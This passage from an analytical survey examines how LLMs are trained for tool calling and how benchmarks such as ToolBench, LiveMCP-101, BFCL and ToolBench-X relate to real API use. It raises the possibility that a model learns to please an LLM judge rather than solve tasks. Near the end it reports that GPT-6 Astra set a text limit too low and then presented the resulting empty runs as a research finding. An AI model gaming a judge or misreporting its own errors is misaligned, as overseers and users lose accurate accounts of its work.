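1. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, solves ToolBench training requests. Its instructions require a plan, some exploratory calls and a correction after any failure. The team discards runs that lack these behaviours or don't resolve the request, and a smaller model imitates the rest. This stage uses 1,500 requests.
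2. The smaller model practises on another 800 requests with GRPO. An attempt earns one point for the right format and another if DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, accepts the result.

The team tested the models on StableToolBench, ToolHop and TMDB, a set of requests to a film database with over 50 APIs. They also rebuilt the ToolLLM method on Qwen2.5-7B, which shows what ToolBench training does for a newer base model. Scores in the table are percentages.

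| Model and training | StableToolBench | TMDB | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 43.4 | 69 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek's ordinary solutions | 53.8 | 65 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolLLM | 52.9 | 68 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolMaster | 66.4 | 86 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 47.6 | 79 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek's ordinary solutions | 59.1 | 70 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ToolMaster | 66.3 | 82 | 45.0 |

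ToolMaster raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 23 points on StableToolBench, 17 on TMDB and 21 on ToolHop, which gives transfer ratios of 0.74 for TMDB and 0.90 for ToolHop. With Qwen3-8B, the ratios fall to 0.16 and 0.34. The TMDB scores are all whole percentages, which suggests the test has about 100 tasks. With so few tasks, Qwen3-8B's 3-point gain there could easily be chance.

Training on ToolBench data (the ToolLLM row) did not improve Qwen2.5-7B's score on TMDB but doubled its score on ToolHop. Much of the ToolHop gain may come from the model making more calls before it stops. On StableToolBench, the untuned model averaged 2.7 calls per task and the ToolLLM version 5.6, and a model that stops after two or three calls can't finish a long chain. By contrast, the ToolLLaMA that ToLeaP retrained from LLaMA-3.1 gained nothing on RoTBench, which tests individual calls.

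Exploration added few calls, as ToolMaster made 5.8 per task, only slightly more than the ToolLLM version. In the run that Gao and colleagues print, the "trial" calls use the user's real data, and the task needed them anyway. The benefit may come as much from checking each result as from experimenting. Removing the exploratory behaviour from the training examples, but keeping the reinforcement learning, lowered the StableToolBench score from 66.4% to 61.5%.

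Gao and colleagues also sorted ToolHop's tools by how closely their documentation resembled that of ToolBench's training tools. On 330 tasks that required tools of low, medium and high similarity, the version without exploration called the more similar tools more often, a sign of shortcut learning. ToolMaster called all three groups about equally often. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that exploration can cause damage when a trial call goes to a tool that changes data. This risk doesn't show up in ToolBench's lookups.

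#### A language model's verdict as the reward

DeepSeek-V3 was the judge during ToolMaster's training, and GPT-4o was the judge on StableToolBench and TMDB. Both received the same instructions for deciding what counts as a pass, so a model could learn to satisfy those instructions, for example by making its successful calls easy to see, without solving more tasks.

Leaving out the reinforcement-learning stage lowered the StableToolBench score from 66.4% to 59.7%. The 6.7-point drop reflects the whole stage, including practice with live tools and the reward for correct format, so the effect of the judge's verdict alone is unknown. Gao and colleagues ran this comparison only on StableToolBench, where training and testing used the same pass criteria.

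ToolHop provides a partial check because its scorer only tests whether the model's output contains the correct answer. ToolMaster's gains there are large for Qwen2.5-7B, and they can't come from satisfying a judge's criteria. But it beat the ToolLLM version by 3.4 points on ToolHop, compared with 13.5 on StableToolBench and 18 on TMDB, the two tests that use a judge. Some of its lead on those two tests may come from the shared criteria. Running ToolHop on the version trained without reinforcement learning would show how much of that stage's benefit remains under a different scorer.

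### ToolCompass: familiar and unfamiliar applications

AppWorld is a set of simulated applications, such as a music service and an online shop, in which a model completes tasks by writing short programs. A test then checks whether the applications are in the right final state, without an LLM judge. In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on 90 tasks that never required Amazon or Gmail, then tested on 168 tasks with familiar applications and 417 that required Amazon, Gmail or both.

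They noticed that a model trained with GRPO represented calls to the same application in similar ways internally, even when the calls did different things. A search for songs and a search for products, by contrast, looked unrelated. ToolCompass adds a training objective that groups calls by function:

1. A language model assigns each AppWorld API to one of 14 functions, such as searching for items or deleting something.
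2. During training, a small extra network turns the model's internal state at the end of each call into a vector *z* of length 1.
3. The method keeps a running average direction *m*ₖ for each function *k* and calculates p(*k*|*z*) = exp(*m*ₖ·*z*/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*m*ⱼ·*z*/τ), where τ is a constant.
4. Training increases this probability for the correct function and pushes different functions apart.

The extra network is needed only during training. The table shows AppWorld success rates, in per cent, for two sizes of Qwen3.5. MatchTIR rewards each step for matching a known correct run.

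| Training | 4B, familiar | 4B, unfamiliar | 9B, familiar | 9B, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.3 | 56.8 | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| MatchTIR | 69.1 | 54.0 | 75.6 | 58.3 |
| ToolRL | 68.5 | 56.1 | – | – |
| ToolMaster | 60.1 | 57.6 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| ToolCompass | 70.6 | 64.8 | 78.2 | 70.0 |

MatchTIR raised the smaller model's score on familiar applications by 11 points and lowered it on unfamiliar ones by 3. The smaller model showed the same pattern with four other methods that reward single steps, which Fang and colleagues also tested, and with ToolRL's reward for matching the correct calls. Each loss is small enough to be noise, and all the comparisons share one GRPO result. Together, though, they suggest that reinforcement learning can still overfit when its reward is close to imitation, because a model can learn a particular solution from detailed rewards instead of learning how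 to find one.

Call counts on unfamiliar applications support the same conclusion. MatchTIR made 20.9 calls per task, of which 4.2 were useful attempts to learn about a tool. GRPO made 31.6 calls, of which 10.5 were useful attempts. ToolCompass made fewer calls than GRPO but more useful attempts, with 12.6 out of 26.5.

On AppWorld, ToolMaster's advantage over plain GRPO was less than 2 points, even on unfamiliar applications, where it should help most. Although a rival team ran this comparison, the result is a reason for caution about ToolMaster's large gains elsewhere. AppWorld allows 40 turns per task, so a model trained on outcomes may learn to explore without being shown how, which could explain the small advantage.

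ToolCompass's gains of 8 and 9 points on unfamiliar applications are the best evidence for its method. The test measures transfer of known functions, such as searching, sending and deleting, to new applications, such as Amazon and Gmail. The team also tested on FTRL's environments, where scores on unfamiliar tools rose by about 4 points for both model sizes. That part of the test has only 32 tasks, and the team used the test tasks to choose its training settings.

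### FinToolSyn: from finance to general tool use

To build FinToolSyn, Huang and colleagues reversed ToolBench's order, first generating requests from invented investor profiles and financial news and then creating tools to serve them. FinToolSyn contains 43,066 tools and 148,984 conversations averaging 8.8 turns. The list of available tools can change from turn to turn and includes irrelevant ones.

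This training raised Qwen3-8B's average from 47.6% to 55.7% and Qwen3-14B's from 47.9% to 58.0% on the team's own financial benchmark of 843 human-checked items. The most striking change was in asking for missing information, the skill that ToolLLaMA lacked, where Qwen3-8B's score rose from 1.9% to 42.3% and Qwen3-14B's from 1.9% to 50.0%. But both models got worse at recognising that no suitable tool was available and at answering directly when no tool was needed. Qwen3-8B's scores on these fell from 46.1% to 30.3% and from 54.5% to 33.7%, respectively. Training on more natural requests evidently doesn't stop a model from calling tools too readily.

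Huang and colleagues say that the tuned models keep their ability outside finance on general tests. If so, the narrow training did no damage, but keeping that ability isn't transfer.

### Separating the data from the method

To help a model handle new tools, developers can collect more varied data or change how they train it. Most of these projects did both, but a few comparisons separate their effects.

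ToolRL compared imitation and GRPO on the same examples, and ToolCompass used the same tasks and rewards as its GRPO baseline, so their gains come from the method. Gao and colleagues retrained FTRL on ToolMaster's data, without the environments that Ye and colleagues had built for it. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on TMDB from 69% to 56%, while ToolMaster raised it to 86%. With Qwen3-8B, the two methods differed by only 1 point, so the effect of the method depends heavily on the base model.

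Hammer's experiment varied only the share of masked names, keeping the method and examples the same. GenTool's comparison is less controlled because the version trained on half of each pair also had fewer examples. Fang and colleagues changed the whole training environment. Plain GRPO on FTRL's environments gave a 4B model 53.0% on AppWorld, only 4 points less than GRPO on AppWorld's own tasks. Without the untuned model's score, we can't tell how much either kind of training added, so the small gap doesn't establish strong transfer. The same paper cites *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* and *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, both from 2026, as evidence that transfer between agent environments is weak.

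None of these experiments varied the number of tools while keeping the number of examples the same, as a test of data diversity requires. A researcher could draw 4,000 examples from 100 tools and another 4,000 from 4,000 tools, then train two copies of one base model on each set, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. Testing all four copies and the base model on unfamiliar tools would show how much the variety of tools helps, and whether reinforcement learning benefits from it more than imitation does.

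## How benchmark scores relate to performance on real APIs

A tuned model used in a product relies on services that behave less predictably than a test. ToolBench called real APIs, but its standard test leaves out most of the difficulties of using them.

| Difficulty in live use | How ToolBench's standard test treats it |
|---|---|
| Finding the right tool among many | The model receives the reference APIs |
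| Logging in and having permission | One key covers every call |
| Rate limits | A blocked call looks like any other failure |
| Changed or wrong documentation | The model reads documentation collected in 2023 |
| Failed calls | The model can pass by giving up after trying everything |
| Actions that alter data | Most calls only look something up |
| Users who leave out information | ChatGPT wrote the details into the requests |

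Calls failed more often as ToolBench's APIs disappeared, but not in a controlled way. Newer tests deliberately add some of these difficulties, and many use a standard that has also changed how products connect to tools.

### The Model Context Protocol

If 20 assistants each need to work with 50 services, developers may have to write up to 1,000 separate connections. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, they need only 70 programs. Each service gets one MCP server, which offers the service's functions as tools in a standard form, and each assistant gets one MCP client, which can connect to any server. An assistant can also retrieve a server's list of tools while running, so nobody has to write the list in advance.

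A task from Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCP-101*, shows how this works. A parent wants to take a nine-year-old to a home game of the child's favourite basketball team, exactly 60 days from today. The only clue is that the team's name owes a debt to a Spielberg science-fiction film. The parent wants a report on the team and a list of Airbnb flats within a 12-minute walk of the arena, for one night, at $150 to $160. A run could go like this:

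1. The client asks each server for its tools and receives their names, descriptions and parameters. In this benchmark, the model gets 76 to 125 tools from 15 servers, most of them irrelevant.
2. The model infers that the film is *Jurassic Park* and the team is the Toronto Raptors, then calls a basketball tool. The client passes the call to the right server, which queries the underlying service and returns the team's details and arena.
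3. The model calls a map tool to locate the arena. At the stated walking speed of 5 km/h, 12 minutes is 1 km.
4. The family arrives the night before the game, so the model searches Airbnb for a stay that starts in 59 days, within the price range.
5. It removes flats that are too far away and calls a file tool to save the report.

If the model searches for day 60 instead of day 59, Airbnb still returns a valid list of flats and no error message. MCP standardises how the model finds and calls tools, but the model still has to supply the right values, and each service still has its own logins, limits and faults.

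Flats and prices change daily, so Yin and colleagues have a second agent do the same task at the same time, following a checked plan. An LLM judge then compares the two results.

### Different rankings on two MCP tests

*MCP-AgentBench* tested ten models on 600 requests, using 33 MCP servers with 188 tools. From 369 candidate servers, it kept only those that ran reliably, worked with text and needed no memory of earlier requests. This selection made the test repeatable but removed many of the difficulties of live use.

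Six of the models also appear in LiveMCP-101, which has 101 tasks. The table shows success rates (%) using ReAct, with extended reasoning switched on for the Claude models.

| Model | MCP-AgentBench | LiveMCP-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 64.7 | 22.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 49.2 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 27.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.7 | 29.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 27.8 | 21.8 |

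Qwen3 scores 15 points higher than Claude 4 Sonnet on one test and 21 points lower on the other. Sampling error alone would not explain either gap, but the two teams may have used different versions of Qwen3.

The tests differ in how many calls their tasks need and how they score answers, which could produce such a reversal. A third of the requests in MCP-AgentBench need only one call, while LiveMCP-101's plans average 5.4 calls. On LiveMCP-101, Qwen3 solved 43% of the easy tasks but only 5% of the hard ones. MCP-AgentBench's judge passes an answer that meets the user's main need, whereas LiveMCP-101 counts only answers that get full marks.

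Rankings can change even within one test. On MCP-AgentBench, switching from ReAct to each model's built-in tool-calling format lowered Qwen3's score from 64.7% to 40.2% and raised Claude 4 Sonnet's from 49.2% to 58.0%. About four-fifths of Qwen3's loss came from tasks that involve several servers, where its average dropped from 57% to 17%, often because it didn't call a tool when it needed one.

Yin and colleagues also sorted the failures on LiveMCP-101. The most common was a well-formed call with the wrong values, such as an incorrect identifier, which affected 16% to 25% of all tasks for the strongest models. Those models made almost no malformed calls, but Llama-3.3-70B made them in 48% of tasks. Training on a call format could therefore help Llama a great deal but the strongest models hardly at all. There is also only weak evidence that skill at filling in values transfers from ToolBench.

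GPT-5 had the highest score on LiveMCP-101 in 2025, at 58.4%. That result is several model generations old, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

### What BFCL's stub functions leave out

Guo and colleagues argue that BFCL can misrepresent how well models work with MCP servers, and that its rankings can differ substantially from reports of real use. They point to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. With built-in tool calling, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53.0% on MCP-AgentBench and GPT-4o scored 30.7%. Part of their evidence is usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Usage is a weak measure of skill, since developers also choose models for price and speed.

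In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), Patel, Sen and colleagues ran 14 models on 309 tasks from BFCL v4. Each model made its calls once in the usual JSON format and once by writing a short Python program. They also ran three of these models on LiveMCP-101.

| Model | BFCL subset, JSON (%) | BFCL subset, Python (%) | LiveMCP-101 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 | 35.6 |
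| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 76.1 | 58.4 |

With JSON calls, GPT-5 scored 10 points below GPT-4o, a much older model that solved far fewer tasks on LiveMCP-101. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, scored only 72.2%. In Python, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o, mainly because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often wrote the characters for a line break instead of an actual line break, which crashed their programs.

The functions in this experiment were stubs that returned their arguments without contacting any service. In one task, the model has to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. A real function would return 43.98 for the first call. The stub returns only the radius, so the model must calculate the circumference itself before making the second call.

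This works for geometry, but no model can calculate a hotel's booking code. A test with such stubs measures whether a model picks the right function and arguments, but not whether it reads a response correctly, notices an error, or avoids paying twice after a timeout. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to tasks where later calls depend on returned values.

BFCL v4 also includes multi-turn tasks with simulated systems, and an audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues covered these tasks. Experts reviewed 200 BFCL attempts by one model and disagreed with the official verdict on 40. Patel and colleagues attribute this 20% error rate to an LLM judge, but according to the audit, BFCL's scorer uses fixed rules that compare calls and the final state of the simulated system. In a sample of 50 multi-turn tasks, 25 attempts failed, 20 of them because the final state didn't match.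 Some of those attempts had skipped a required action, while others differed only in punctuation or in details the user hadn't asked about.

### Faults that a model can recover from

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolBench-X, a test of how models handle unreliable tools. It uses new tasks and Python tools written by a language model, not ToolBench's tasks. The team then added one of five kinds of fault to each task. An automatic run and human reviewers both checked that every task still had at least one route to the correct answer. The final set has 1,106 tasks. The last column below shows the average over the twelve models tested.

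| Fault | Example | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right value arrives with an added unit or inside another field | 58 |
| Specification drift | A field's name differs from the documentation | 42 |
| Execution failure | A valid call times out | 33 |
| Cross-source conflict | Two tools return inconsistent evidence | 32 |
| Invocation error | Software between the model and the tool drops an argument | 26 |

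The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 41.0%. To find out why models failed, the team ran five models on 200 tasks under four conditions. Without the faults, success rates were roughly 35 to 50 points higher. After a failure, ten more rounds of interaction recovered only 3.5 to 11.5 points, but a short hint about the fault recovered 25.5 to 35.5. The models could usually recover once they knew what was wrong, so their main weakness was diagnosis. Simply retrying was the most common reaction to a failed call and had little relation to overall accuracy.

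These scores aren't estimates of success in a product, because every task contains a fault. If a share *f* of real tasks involves a fault, and a model succeeds at rate *c* without faults and *r* with them, its overall success rate is

(1 − *f*)*c* + *fr*.

Suppose model A succeeds on 95% of clean tasks and 40% of faulty ones, and model B on 88% and 60%. Model B has the higher overall success rate only if faults affect more than about 26% of tasks. Two companies could therefore rank the models differently and both be right, because one has more reliable services.

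Realistic faults make such comparisons more useful. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) bases its faults on failures reported in public GitHub issues and tests 21 models. Bug reports show that a fault happens, but not how often, so a company still has to estimate *f* from its own logs. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) covers permissions and retry limits, with 6,800 tasks that each have a fixed budget of steps, calls and retries. Methods that used the tools' formal specifications recovered better from some faults, but overall success remained limited, partly because of authorisation failures, which more retries can't fix when a permission is missing.

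Training can improve recovery. *Bench2Robust* (2026) distinguishes cases where the original route still works, where the model must switch to another route, and where no route is left. On new retail tasks, reinforcement learning raised robustness by 6.3 points, structured recovery information in the prompt raised it by 16.8, and the two together raised it by 20.7, with no measurable loss on clean tasks. These tasks used the benchmark's original tools, so the result shows transfer to new tasks but not to new APIs.

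### Different failures behind similar scores

A model that never calls a needed tool and one that ignores the tool's response may both give the wrong answer. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these failures with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from what the model probably remembers from training, so the answer shows whether the model used the response. The other 250 tasks come with the same tools but don't require any of them.

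Grok-4.3, the best of 19 models, called the tool and used its response properly in 86.3% of the tasks that required a tool. The results for the three models below show why that measure isn't enough.

| Model | Used the tool properly (%) | Ignored the response (%) | Called a tool needlessly (%) | Correct when no tool was needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 11.2 | 77.7 | 8.9 |
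| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 30.4 | 98.4 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B are almost the same size, but their scores differ by 16 points on the first measure and 89 on the last. ToolBench's standard test would barely penalise needless calls, so a developer of a general assistant should test the model on requests that need no tool, both before and after training, especially when starting from Llama-3.1.

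ToolFailBench rewards a model for relying on a tool over its own memory, whereas ToolBench-X often requires a model to treat what a tool returns as possibly wrong. A model that accepted every response could do very well on the first and badly on the second. Real services require a model to do both, so a good score on one test can be mistaken for overall skill.

### ToolRLA, an assistant in daily use

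The most direct way to relate benchmark scores to real use is to measure the same system in both. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) reports a ToolBench pass rate for an assistant that more than 80 investment advisers used for three months, at about 1,200 requests a day.

The assistant is based on Qwen3-14B and has 20 tools connected to the company's systems. Training had three stages:

1. The model imitated 4,200 solutions that had run successfully in a sandbox, a test environment with a copy of the company's data.
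2. It practised with GRPO and received a reward for each attempt.
3. It trained with DPO on 2,038 pairs of answers that compliance officers had ranked. This taught it to avoid subtler violations, such as speculating about a client's feelings.

The reward in the second stage was

reward = format + correctness + efficiency + compliance,

where each of the first three parts is between 0 and 1, and compliance is 0 or, if the answer breaks a financial rule, −10. Correctness is itself a product: tool names × coverage × parameter accuracy. If the model calls three of four required tools and gets 80% of the parameter values right, it earns 1 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If it invents a tool name, the first factor is 0 and so is the product. Replacing the product with a sum lowered task completion on the company's own test from 88% to 80%, since the model could then make up for a wrong tool with good parameters.

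| Measure | Compared with | Comparison | ToolRLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench pass rate | GPT-4, from earlier papers | 46.2% | 51.3% |
| Tasks completed, company test | Untuned Qwen3-14B | 40% | 91% |
| Tasks completed, company test | Company's previous system | 62% | 91% |
| Requests retried by hand, live | Company's previous system | 28% | 9% |
| Requests abandoned, live | Company's previous system | 35% | 14% |
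| Time per consultation, live | Company's previous system | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |

The paper's abstract presents the rise from 62% to 91% as a result of deployment, but the same figures appear in the results for a fixed set of 500 past requests. The live results, in the last three rows, suggest that the advisers found the new assistant much more useful.

The live improvement can't be linked to a ToolBench gain, because Liu gives no ToolBench score for untuned Qwen3-14B or for the previous system. Qwen3 might have beaten the old GPT-4 figure without any of this training. The system's design also changed along with the training, since the previous system passed each request through a chain of separate models, while ToolRLA uses one model that can react to errors. Liu also compared two periods instead of assigning requests at random, so other changes at the company could have contributed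 to the improvement.

A stronger study would test four versions of the model on ToolBench, the untuned one and one from after each training stage, and then randomly assign live requests among them. This would show whether the stages that raise the ToolBench score also help the advisers. It still wouldn't show whether training on ToolBench helps them, because the model would be trained on a company's own APIs.

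Wrong parameter values, mainly badly formatted identifiers and dates, caused 39% of the failures Liu examined in the deployment, which agrees with the findings from LiveMCP-101. When a field in one of the company's APIs was renamed, attempts in the sandbox scored zero for accuracy for two days, but the change wouldn't have affected scores on a benchmark with recorded responses.

### Benchmark indices and real work

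For the strongest current models, the best comparison between benchmarks and actual work comes from the research group Epoch AI. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave six models tasks from the group's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees (*We tried to automate Epoch*).

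In that round, the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were close on both the tasks and the index. Each met 65% of the requirements on average, and their index scores were 166 and 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested their successors and four other models on Epoch's work. None met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index, so a leading benchmark score didn't mean a model could take over the work.

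These results depend on a small number of tasks from one organisation. The October round had only 11 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, with 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did poorly in software engineering, so the overall ranking is a poor guide for a company that mainly needs help with programming.

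Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for the benchmark, and an output that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest. In one failure similar to those on ToolBench-X, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

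There is also good evidence that benchmark scores reflect real ability. New models tend to improve on many tests at once, including tests with little in common. GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index and came within three points of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software index. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and needs about half the time per task. Models have also improved at practical work. They failed every task in Epoch's first, smaller attempt to automate its work, but by October Fable 5.1 could make basic charts well enough for Epoch to hand over part of that job.

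Benchmarks are better at showing progress between model generations than at ranking models of similar ability. GPT-5 scored far above GPT-4o on LiveMCP-101, as expected from its general ability, but small differences among leading models often change with the task, call format or scorer. Fine-tuning on ToolBench trains an existing model on one narrow source of data, so there is less reason to expect the broad improvement that comes with a new generation.
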